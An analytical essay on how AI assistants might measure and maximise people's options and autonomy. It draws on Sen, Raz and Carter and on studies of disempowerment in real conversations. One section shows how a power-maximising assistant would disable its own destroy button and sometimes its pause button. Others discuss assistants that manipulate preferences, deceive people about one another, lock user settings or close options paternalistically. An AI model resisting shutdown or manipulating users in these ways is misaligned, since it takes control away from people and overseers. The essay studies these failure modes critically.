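The wording of a goal can matter as much as its weight. If the goal is "spend my savings at the casino", the person is certain to be able to achieve it, so it adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. If the goal is "be rich by Friday" and the plan is to bet everything on one number at roulette, the chance of success is 1 in 37, which adds only 0.0007 when $\zeta$ is 2. Neither wording depends on a judgment about harm, but the first protects the option to gamble far more than the second. Gamblers have different goals, so a designer who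 picks one wording for all of them will misdescribe some.

### When predictions need judgments

Almost any goal has somebody who holds it, so this test, taken literally, would keep both gambling and torture on the list. Designers therefore need a cut-off, such as one person in a thousand. Whether a goal meets the cut-off is a factual question, but choosing one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred determines which minorities the assistant will ignore.

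Designers also have to choose whose goals the assistant learns. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a graduate who would like to be a civil engineer but whose society considers most occupations unsuitable for women and removes them from her choices. An assistant that learned its goals from the women around Jill would seldom come across engineering. One that also learned from men, or from women elsewhere, would include it. A designer who prefers the wider group probably does so for a good moral reason, which is that Jill's society treats women unfairly.

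A designer who takes the list from large language models, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, could end up with a list of respectable goals while believing it contained common ones. Developers train these models to steer people away from harm, so a model might leave gambling out of a list of common goals.

Predictions about what one person wants can be tested, but they don't settle which want should take priority when two conflict. Someone with a gambling problem may want to gamble tonight and also want never to gamble again, and an assistant could be 90% sure of both. Their behaviour gives more evidence of the first want, because they act on it every evening. A designer could argue that the second should take priority because the person would endorse it after reflection. That may well be correct, but more data about what the person wants can't establish that reflective wants should take priority.

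People also stop wanting things they can't have. Amartya Sen's lecture *Freedom of Choice: Concept and Content* (1987) describes a disabled person who cannot move about freely, has come to terms with this, and takes pleasure in small mercies. Sen argues that measuring this person's happiness or satisfied desires would miss what they lack. Predicting their goals could miss it for the same reason. To correct for this, the designer has to judge that mobility matters for people who no longer ask for it.

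### An older argument about bad options

Economists and philosophers were debating how to count bad options well before anyone built an assistant to preserve people's options. Under Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 theorem, which ranks menus by the number of options, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three good ones. Sen found this absurd. In his example, the person choosing regards the options as dreadful, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone else's view of what is good for them.

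Foster traces the problem to the axiom that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. He keeps that axiom and weakens the other two, so that a new option need not add any freedom and a gap between two menus can close when both gain the same option. The only rankings that then satisfy all three axioms count the options on a menu up to some limit. These rankings never place the original three life paths on menu B above the eight paint colours on menu A. The two menus tie if the limit is three or lower, and menu A ranks higher if the limit is above three.

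The natural way to account for quality is to judge each menu by the option the person most prefers. For someone who wants to study, menu B is then worth exactly as much as a menu with only the college course. Sen points out in his lecture that standard economics values menus this way, and he objects that this leaves out any value in having a choice. In his example, a person who fasts and a person with no food go equally hungry, but only the first has chosen to. If that person's food disappears, they can no longer fast.

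A recovering gambler who walks past the casino every evening is in a similar position. They never intend to go in, but they achieve something that closing the casino would make impossible. To protect this achievement, an assistant would need a model with separate states for "kept my savings when I could have gambled them" and "kept my savings". Many recovering gamblers, though, would much rather see the casino shut. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) treats it as an empirical question whether people value extra options for their own sake or only as a means to a better choice.

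### Not knowing one's future tastes

Options a person doesn't want now may also be useful if their tastes change. Foster compares this with David Kreps's 1979 analysis of flexibility, in which extra options have value because the person has yet to find out what they will want. Kenneth Arrow proposed a version in 1995 that gives each possible set of tastes a probability. The value of a menu $M$ is

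$$V(M)=\sum_k p_k\,\max_{x\in M}u_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that the person turns out to have tastes $k$, and $u_k(x)$ is how much they would then value option $x$. An assistance game makes the same calculation when the assistant opens a menu and leaves the choice to the person.

For example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the person will come to value gambling at 1 and each life path at 0.4. Otherwise, they will value one of the life paths at 1 and gambling at 0. Menu B is worth 1 with gambling and $0.98+0.02\times0.4=0.988$ without it. The option is therefore worth keeping if doing so loses less than 0.012 in value elsewhere, and we can conclude this without judging whether gambling is good for the person.

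But the designer needs a source for the 2% and the 0.4. Kreps derives a similar sum from a person's choices between menus. Those choices can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it would matter, because only the product of the two affects what the person chooses. Someone who pays to hold a college place may expect to want it, or may think they probably won't but that missing it would be terrible if they did. A designer who learns a weight from this behaviour and treats it as a probability could be wrong by a large factor.

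The formula also doesn't settle which tastes to include. Foster points out that including every conceivable taste, which seems the most respectful policy, can reduce Arrow's measure to a plain count of the options if every possible ordering is equally likely. Three dreadful options then count the same as three good ones, the result Sen objected to, because for every ordering that puts the dreadful options at the bottom, an equally likely one puts them at the top.

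### Preferences a reasonable person might have

To avoid that result, someone has to leave out some tastes or make them less likely. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, proposed judging choice by the preferences a reasonable person might have. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, later worked out axioms for this approach. One of their rules counts the options that at least one reasonable preference would rank first on the menu. The same count can use other sets of preferences, with different results for menu B:

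| Preferences that count | With gambling | Without gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Only a preference for studying | 1 | 1 |
| Any preference that somebody holds | 4 | 3 |
| Preferences a reasonable person might have | 3 | 3 |

The last row assumes that no reasonable person would rank gambling first. Closing the option then counts as no loss, as it did when the designer left gambling off the list of goals.

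This test counts a preference if a reasonable person *might* have it, even if most wouldn't. It isn't simply a test of welfare, because far more people would call it reasonable to give all one's savings to famine relief than to lose them at roulette, though both leave the same bank balance. The test also doesn't help much with the choice between paint and a career. A reasonable person might prefer any of the eight colours, so menu A still scores 8.

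The rule can also lower a menu's score when a better option is added. Suppose somebody offers the person a grant that pays for all three life paths, one after another, and every reasonable preference ranks the grant first. The count for menu B then falls from 3 to 1. An assistant that maximised this count would decline the grant on the person's behalf.

*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* suggests that the problem extends beyond this rule. The paper gives five conditions that seem true if freedom of choice is valuable in itself, then presents a counterexample showing that they cannot all be true. One condition is that adding an option never makes freedom of choice less valuable. Another is that an option adds nothing if every rational person must rank it below those already available. A designer who wants reasonableness to decide which options count may therefore have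 to give up another condition that seemed obvious.

Sugden later argued for respecting people's freedom to act on preferences they haven't thought through. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) starts from the convention in economics of treating a person's preferences as that person's own standard of value. On this view, an impulsive wish to visit the casino also belongs on the list.

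### Significant freedoms and freedom as such

In a 1979 essay, the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that nobody can measure freedom without deciding which freedoms are significant. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Traffic lights stop people many times a day, whereas many people seldom or never worship in public, so counting restricted acts might make Albanians seem freer. Taylor thought this ridiculous, because religion matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

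Taylor's argument supports giving the life paths more weight than the paint, but it also requires the designer to say what makes a freedom significant. Surveys could supply the weights if a freedom is significant because people care more about it, but if it is significant because it matters more in a good human life, the weights are openly value judgments.

The philosopher Ian Carter resists this move. Carter (2021) says in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that liberals generally treat freedom as a standard independent of wellbeing and other goods. In his own work he argues that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things it allows people to do, partly because nobody can know in advance which of those things will matter.

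On Carter's view, an assistant that closes the casino makes the person less free even if it makes them better off. The designer can still think the gain in welfare is worth the loss of freedom, but has to admit the loss. This is more honest than removing gambling from the goal set and reporting that the person has lost nothing. Sen agrees to this extent, since his lecture treats how much freedom a person has and how much it contributes to their wellbeing as separate questions.

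Carter's view is less helpful with the two menus. If the amount of freedom depends on how much action is available, regardless of its purpose, the eight colours may well offer more freedom.

### Paternalism without a welfare term

The problems so far come from the list of goals and their weights. Even if every goal counts equally, an assistant can also become paternalistic by trying to protect what the person will be able to do later.

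Suppes argued in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision* that it often seems reasonable to maximise one's later freedom of choice rather than one's current expected utility. He doubted that anyone has a utility function complete enough to take proper account of future freedom. Maximising later freedom is sensible advice for a person planning their own life, but it has different consequences when an assistant follows it on someone else's behalf.

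Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to withhold dangerous means but haven't proved this in general. The gambling case shows how it could happen. Suppose gambling is on the list with full weight, and the assistant follows the simplest version of their rule, which keeps the total of $2^{-I}$ low over time. This year the person has four options if the assistant leaves gambling open and three if it doesn't. Next year they have three options if they still have their savings and one if they have lost them.

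Closing the casino gives a total of $1/3+1/3$, or 0.67, if the two years count equally. Leaving it open gives

$$\tfrac14+(1-q)\times\tfrac13+q\times1,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the person gambles. This is lower than 0.67 only if $q$ is below 12.5%. If the loss affects ten later years instead of one, the threshold drops to 1.25%.

The assistant therefore leaves gambling available to people who are unlikely to gamble and closes it to those who want to. A more accurate $q$ only makes the assistant better at identifying the people who want to gamble. An assistance game would do the reverse, because it gives more weight to goals the person probably has.

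The formula contains no term for welfare, but the result looks much like paternalism in Dworkin's sense. The designer has decided that the person's good includes having options later, and that this can outweigh a choice they want to make now. Closing the casino may be weak paternalism toward a gambler who hopes to get rich, because betting is a poor means to that end, but it is strong paternalism toward one who loves the risk itself.

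### The assistant that won't let itself be destroyed

The same reasoning applies to the assistant itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. They find that it will disable the destroy button in most cases. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or depends too heavily on its help.

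Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant's help raises a person's power from 2 bits to 3, and that a working destroy button adds another bit because the person can then choose whether to keep the assistant. Pressing the button would permanently return the person to 2 bits. Each day counts 0.99 times as much as the day before. Under the simplest rule, the assistant leaves the button working only if the chance that the person presses it on a given day is below about 0.5%.

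A pause is much less serious. The paused assistant gives no help, but the person can restart it, and that choice is worth 1 bit. The person therefore has 3 bits during the pause, as many as with a running assistant and no buttons, so the assistant loses nothing by leaving the pause button on.

This depends on the assistant's help being worth only 1 bit. If its help raised the person's power from 2 bits to 6, the assistant would also disable the pause button, unless the person would keep it paused less than about 7% of the time. The more useful the assistant is, the less time it will let the person keep it paused. This is worrying, since a person may want to stop using an assistant because they have come to depend on it.

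Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such refusals are undesirable, since the assistant refuses only when doing so increases human power as the measure defines it. That defence assumes the measure is right. If a person wants the assistant gone and accepts having fewer options afterwards, an assistant that refuses is overriding that goal for the sake of the person's other goals.

### Fences, drugs and predicted mistakes

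Some interference of this kind seems plainly right. In a forum debate about AI that empowers people, one participant listed restrictions that most people accept, including fences beside stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that cover live wires. A defender of empowerment replied that these restrictions are empowering, because death, disability and addiction remove far more options than the restrictions do.

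The first participant answered that this works only with a model of human irrationality, which is correct under the standard formula for empowerment. If a child upstairs can reach four rooms or fall down the stairs, the five possible results give 2.32 bits of empowerment. A fence is useful only because the child might actually fall, but it removes one result and leaves 2 bits. A longer horizon doesn't help, because standard empowerment takes the maximum over everything the child could do, and removing an action can't raise a maximum.

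The defender denied that the AI needs a model of irrationality. In his view, it should judge the child's options using its own, better understanding of the world, in which falling leads to injury. But the AI also has to predict how the particular person will behave, because a careful adult facing the same stairs gains nothing from the fence. Measures such as individual power can take that behavior into account, which is why they can recommend a fence where standard empowerment can't.

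Once the assistant relies on such predictions, it is hard to say where it should stop. A capable AI may know more than any adult about debt, addiction or careers, and could treat all adults as a parent treats a toddler near stairs. Carter's work on "opacity respect" offers one limit. Roughly, it holds that once people meet a minimum standard of competence, respecting them means not grading how well they reason. Individual power depends on how often the person will choose wrongly, so calculating it requires such a grade. Refusing to use the grade would keep the assistant from closing the casino, but also from noticing that an order form confuses its user.

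### Letting the person set the weights

Sen's lecture calls the weighting of different capabilities "inescapably evaluational", and that seems right for any measure that combines options into a score. The designer has to decide what counts as one goal, how much next year matters compared with this year, and what to do when a person's wants conflict. But an evaluative choice isn't always a welfare judgment. A designer can weight gambling and studying equally because they don't think it is their place to rank them, without believing that gambling is good for anybody.

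A designer can therefore avoid declaring that a goal is bad for the person, but it is harder to avoid deciding how far to protect people from their own choices. An assistant optimized only for the person's present power would never close the casino, but it would also help someone sign away their house on an impulse, which few designers would accept. When the assistant denies the person a choice they want now to preserve options they may want later, it is acting on somebody's view of what is good for them over time.

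Stating these choices openly helps, because people can then object to them or use a different assistant. For example, someone who reads that the list omits gambling knows the assistant won't protect that goal. Openness helps much less when a person has no alternative, for instance because their bank supplies the assistant. They still can't refuse a rule that someone else made for their own good.

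Letting the person set the weights answers the charge more directly. Some gamblers already ask casinos to bar them. An assistant that blocks gambling at the person's request carries out their decision, even if it has to refuse them later in the evening. The designer still has to choose the default settings, which many people will never change, and how long someone must wait before a change takes effect. The wait has to be long enough that the person can't undo the ban when they most need it, but short enough that they can correct a real mistake.

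The assistant must also have no reason to interfere with the settings. If the person removes gambling from the list, the score for menu B falls from 2 bits to 1.58, so an assistant that maximises the score has a reason to talk the person out of removing it. It would also have a reason to suggest new goals the person doesn't care about. And if it predicted that the person would use the settings to give up options, it could lock the settings for the same reason it disables its destroy button. The person's authority over the weights therefore has to be a fixed rule that the assistant cannot trade off against bits of power. Nayebi's design has such a rule, because it puts deference to the human ahead of every other objective.

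## Does having more achievable goals mean having more autonomy?

Letting people set the weights gives them authority over the score, but a high score still shows only that many goals are achievable. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. He explained what "adequate" means by imagining two people who lack such a range. One has only trivial choices, and the other has to do whatever is necessary to survive.

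### Trivial choices and forced ones

Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has food and feels no pain, but he can choose only when to eat, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his left ear. In Wall's version, nobody pushed or tricked him into the pit. Since no other person controls him, the lack of worthwhile options must be keeping him from living on his own terms.

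Three yes-or-no choices have eight combinations, so the man has 3 bits of empowerment if the assistant's model records them all. That is the same as for the eight paint colours, and more than the 1.58 bits for choosing between a job abroad, caring for a parent and studying. Pulling him out would still raise the state count, because he could scratch his ear just as well on the surface and do much else. But the count badly overstates his autonomy. Lowering him a bell that he could ring or leave alone would add 1 bit, the same as doubling the number of careers open to somebody else.

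Counting goals works better here. If the list contains the four goals from the two-menu example and "stay alive", the man can achieve only the last, so his individual power is 0 bits. This result depends on leaving ear-scratching off the list. When the measure treats every state as a goal, the pit scores $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits.

In Raz's example of the hounded woman, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never gets to think about anything else. Suppose each hour she can run to any of eight hiding places, only one of which is safe. Her empowerment over that hour is 3 bits, because surviving in one place and dying in each of the other seven count as eight different results.

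Effective empowerment, which counts only the influence people actually use, comes closer to measuring autonomy. The animal's position determines where the woman runs, so her action is completely predictable and her score is zero. But a person who always chooses to study also scores zero, so predictability can't distinguish a forced choice from a wholehearted one.

The woman's individual power depends on what the assistant's model predicts she would do. If it predicts that she would sit down and write if her goal were to write a poem, her capability for that goal is close to 1, even if the animal kills her an hour later, because the formula treats a goal as achieved once she reaches it. If the model predicts that she would run from the animal whatever her goal was, her capability for everything except staying alive is close to zero, and she scores about 0 bits, like the man in the pit. That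 seems right, but the model has to include fear and exhaustion to produce this score. The same goes for someone who works every waking hour to pay the rent, since a college place adds little to their autonomy if they would never have a free evening to use it.

Weights learned from behaviour do badly here. Everything the woman does suggests that she wants to survive, so an assistant that learned from her behaviour would put almost all the weight on survival. Since she keeps surviving, it would give her an almost perfect score.

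### Projects a person has already chosen

Learned weights do better when a person has committed to something. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm. He needs to keep farming to lead the life he has chosen, and if he can't, he may not have an adequate range of options, however many other jobs there are. Wall calls options that a person needs in this way "vital".

Suppose the farmer can either farm or take a job in town. If he gave up the land, he could no longer farm, but the money would open three other careers. If we count every goal he is sure he can achieve equally, the total rises from two to four, or from 1 bit to 2, so giving up the farm scores higher. Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that he wants to farm and gives each of the other four careers a 2.5% chance of being the one he wants. The goals within his reach then have a total weight of 0.925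 if he keeps the farm and 0.1 if he doesn't, so the assistant protects the farm.

Wall also argues that autonomous people need to be able to close off some of their own options. Any binding commitment, such as marriage, does this, but people use commitments to shape their lives. He therefore rejects the idea that more options always serve autonomy better, and asks instead whether enough good options remain after the commitment. None of the scores has a threshold at which the remaining options count as enough.

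### When the assistant changes what the person wants

The weakness of a learned weighting is that an assistant can raise the score by changing what the person wants. In the two-menu example, a call to a decorator raised the paint menu's score from 0.25 to 0.9. If the person had never made that call and the assistant had instead spent a week persuading them to want paint, the score would also have risen to 0.9, even though the menu had no new colours.

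An assistant that scores the future using the weights it will have then has a reason to do this, because 0.9 is more than the 0.75 it could get by opening the life paths at once. It could get even closer to 1 by persuading the person to want one of the life paths. The score rises when the person comes to want whatever they are going to get. When the weights are probabilities, they add up to 1, so anyone whose every wish is within reach gets the highest possible score, including a man who, after enough years in the pit, hopes only for his next meal.

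Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants, because a master could then free a slave by teaching the slave to want nothing the master forbids. He instead counted all the options open to a person, including those the person doesn't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* quotes two questions that Berlin distinguished. The first concerns the area in which others leave a person alone, and the second concerns "what, or who, is the source of control". Measures of options address only the first question.

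Wanting less isn't always a sign of somebody else's control, since people sometimes train themselves to want less. Carter and Huseynli, in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty*, report that Berlin associated something like this view with Epictetus, though more with the wise person's independence than with getting rid of desires. The contented slave lacks that independence.

The slave is an extreme case of *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can have. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that these preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what really explains the preference. This is a useful test for persuasion. If the assistant argues openly that a fresh coat of paint would be cheap and cheering, and the person agrees, they know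 why they want it. If it instead shows them paint samples whenever they are tired and discouraged, they probably don't, even though the weight on repainting could rise equally in both cases.

The assistant can change what a person wants without trying to. Suppose it opens the paint menu, and over the following year the person stops thinking about the career they can no longer have. Their behaviour now suggests that they never much wanted that career. An assistant that learns from this behaviour will treat it as evidence that opening the menu was the right choice.

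### Whose wants should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. They give the person a changeable condition, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including their moods and beliefs as well as their preferences. The assistant's action $a_t$ influences both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$:

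$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

If the person starts asking for paint after a week of hints, an assistant whose model keeps $\theta$ fixed may infer that they wanted paint all along.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If the AI judges every step by what Bob wants at the time, five exposures are worth $-100+4\times100=300$, so it shows him the theories. By Bob's original preferences, the same five exposures are worth −500.

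Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement come close to optimising the first figure, because they count the clicks users make after their preferences have changed. Judging everything by the person's initial wants would fix the example, but it would create a different problem, *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would have a reason to keep him believing in them. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

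"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI that can influence people's preferences. Each one either rewards influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. The paper also points out that the same rewards could describe influence that seems welcome, such as an AI coaxing a reluctant person into taking up exercise. So rewards alone may not contain enough information to distinguish manipulation from help.

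A fixed list of equally weighted goals removes the assistant's incentive to change what people want. The paint menu scores 0 bits and the life paths 1.58 bits whatever the person currently wants, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the person's mind. But the neutral count leaves out the harm if persuasion happens for another reason, such as a paint company paying for it. Turner's non-obstruction criterion includes that harm because it compares what happens with what the person originally wanted.

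A fixed list of goals also does not protect people's beliefs. Heitzig and Potham concede that their assistant might mislead people about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make goals harder to achieve. Raz's condition of independence rules out manipulation of either desires or beliefs.

### Options that depend on someone's goodwill

An assistant can also have power over a person without changing what they want or believe. Suppose it controls the person's savings and could take away their menu of life paths at any moment, but never will. Heitzig and Potham calculate what a person can achieve given what the assistant will do, so the menu still scores 1.58 bits, the same as for someone who controls their own money. Empowerment is also the same for both people.

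Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz's statement that independence, one of the conditions of autonomy, "cannot be reduced to any of the others". Raz thought independence was about how people stand in relation to each other. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* likewise concludes that his account of autonomy is deeply relational. A list of achievable goals doesn't describe these relations unless one of the goals is itself about them, such as not needing anyone's permission.

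As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start trying to reduce people's power. This gives the assistant a reason to make people less dependent on it.

For example, suppose the assistant could either carry out the arrangements for any of the three life paths, with certain success, or teach the person to manage alone, with an 80% success rate. Count "leave everything as it is" as a fourth goal, and set $\zeta$, the preference for reliability, to 2. Helping then scores $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, and teaching scores $\log_2(1+3\times0.8^2)$, or 1.55 bits, so the assistant has no reason to teach. Now suppose the assistant assumes that it might fail, which would leave a person who relied on it with only the fourth goal and a score of 0 bits. Under the simplest version of the rule, which keeps the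 total of $2^{-I}$ low, teaching is better when the chance of failure is above about 12%. If the assumed risk is 1% a month, the chance of failure passes that level after about 13 months, so teaching is better for anything further away.

This helps, but the complaint about the savings was that the assistant *could* take away the options, even if there was no chance that it would. To address this, a designer has to make the assistant plan for a betrayal that the designer may consider almost impossible. The size of the assumed risk then reflects how much the designer values independence.

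### Who makes the choice

According to Penner, Raz also distinguished the capacity for autonomy from the achievement of an autonomous life. The three conditions make up the capacity, and people achieve autonomy by using it to become part authors of their own lives. Someone could meet all three conditions and then let an assistant do everything.

Suppose a student's goal is to hold a degree, and the assistant can write every essay without anyone noticing. The student's capability for that goal is close to 1. Their capability for understanding the subject might be close to 0, but this affects the score only if understanding is one of the listed goals. A designer can include goals such as "write my own essays", as long as the states in the assistant's model record who wrote the essays and not only whether the student got the certificate.

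Authorship also involves how people decide. Sebastiano Bavetta and Francesco Guala's *Autonomy-Freedom and Deliberation* (2003) connects autonomy to the deliberation behind a choice, so the range of options is only part of what matters. Two people might have the same three life paths open to them. One spends a month weighing the job abroad against their parent's needs. The other asks an assistant which path to take and follows the answer. Both have 1.58 bits of individual power and would have the same empowerment.

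Effective empowerment is again the exception. If the second person always follows the assistant's advice, anyone who has seen the advice can predict what that person will do, so their score is zero. This gives an assistant trained on the measure a reason not to make the person's decisions for them. Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant similarly learned to stop where the programmer had a choice to make. But an assistant trained this way could withhold good advice from someone who had thought carefully and would have agreed with it.

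### What happens in real conversations

People already hand decisions to AI assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. One language model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from no risk to severe. In a separate check, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating.

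They define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as expressions of regret:

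| What the conversation may distort | Typical pattern | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms that the user is under surveillance | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The assistant declares a partner "toxic" and says who is right | None found |
| Actions | The assistant writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The study probably undercounted signs of actual harm, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant. It also looked at each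 conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether anyone grew more dependent over months.

Most of these harms would not show up as lost options. If an assistant convinces someone of a conspiracy theory, they can still go to the same places and do the same things, so their empowerment doesn't change. But their individual power may fall, because acting on false beliefs makes them less likely to achieve their goals. The paint order form with shuffled labels had the same effect.

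Distorted value judgments are the hardest for any of these measures to detect. A user who lets the assistant decide whether their partner is a bad person can still stay or leave, so a neutral count doesn't change. A count with learned weights may even rise if the user becomes more certain about leaving.

With distorted actions, the scores can go up even as the person's autonomy goes down. Users who sent romantic messages written by the assistant quickly and reliably achieved the goal of sending a good message, but some then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had failed to speak for themselves, which few designers would think to list as a goal.

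User ratings don't reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. An assistant that learned its goal weights from approval would therefore learn to continue some of these conversations. Potential for harm also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why.

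Their definition also has a blind spot, because it deliberately "concerns outcomes, not capacities". They say a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the prison. By that standard, the man in the pit may count as empowered, since he understands his situation and acts on his values as far as the pit allows. They leave cases where AI narrows people's options to future work.

### How well assistants support agency

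Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test assistants directly. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action, and they score six kinds of behaviour that should support it. For each one, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked the assistants' replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The averages below cover 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The last column applies the measures of options to each failure:

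| Behaviour | Average score | Would a failure register as lost options? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 24.2% | Yes, in individual power, if the assistant acts on a wrong guess |
| Maintain social boundaries | 33.0% | Only if the relationship crowds out other goals |
| Encourage learning | 33.5% | Only if the measure allows for the loss of the assistant |
| Defer important decisions | 39.2% | No, because the user can still ignore the advice |
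| Correct misinformation | 39.6% | Yes, in individual power, because false beliefs make goals harder to achieve |
| Avoid value manipulation | 42.1% | No |

An assistant can protect one part of a person's agency well and another poorly. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the lowest average of any developer for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Models from xAI were the best at correcting misinformation and the worst at leaving important decisions to the user. These differences are a reason to distrust any single score.

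The measures also differ on the test of value manipulation. In this test, imaginary users care about something very unusual, such as palindromes, and face a decision in which it conflicts with something conventional, such as money. The assistant loses points for steering them towards the money. Under the neutrality axiom, a palindrome goal counts as much as any other, so an assistant that follows the axiom has a reason to keep that goal achievable if it is on the list. An assistant with learned weights would at first treat the goal as very improbable.

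These results are only a rough guide to what happens to real users. Each test is a single message, and people disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, agreement between one person's marks and the average of everyone else's was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The model that did the marking agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, partly because some users would reasonably rather get an immediate answer than a clarifying question.

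### Measuring one condition of three

Defenders of these measures can accept nearly all of this. Raz treats options as one of the three conditions of autonomy, and a measure of one condition isn't faulty just because it leaves out the others. Options are also the condition an assistant can most easily measure, since it can work out whether a door is locked much more easily than whether a wish is authentic. Sharma and colleagues mostly had to settle for measuring potential harm because authenticity is so hard to judge. Carter also holds that the freedom to do things has value apart from autonomy.

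Having options also supports the other conditions of autonomy. Someone with savings and another place to live is harder to coerce, and someone who has seen several ways of life has more to deliberate about. Some harms are themselves losses of options, as when the assistants that Yang and colleagues tested left a bystander trapped in a corner. A study of beliefs and values would not have detected this harm.

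This is a good reply if the assistant only measures options, but it is weaker if the assistant tries to maximise them, because that gives it reasons to undermine the conditions of autonomy it doesn't measure. Deceiving two people about each other can raise both their scores, and making someone wholly dependent on help that never fails can raise that person's score. Raz's condition also requires only an *adequate* range of options, so a designer who values the third bit of options as much as the first goes beyond what Raz thought autonomy requires.

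The table sets out whether each score reflects the change in autonomy in the cases above, with standard empowerment as the state count unless it says otherwise:

| Case | State count | Neutral goal count | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the pit | No, trivial choices count in full | Yes, if the list leaves out trivial goals | Only until he stops hoping for more |
| Hounded woman | No, fatal choices count too | Yes, if the model predicts that she will always run | No, she seems to want only survival |
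| Farmer who could swap the farm for other careers | No | No | Yes |
| Person whom the assistant persuades to want paint | No, the score stays the same | No, the score stays the same | No, the score rises |
| Options the assistant could withdraw | No | Only with an assumed risk of failure | Only with an assumed risk of failure |
| Person who follows all the assistant's advice | Only with effective empowerment | No | No |
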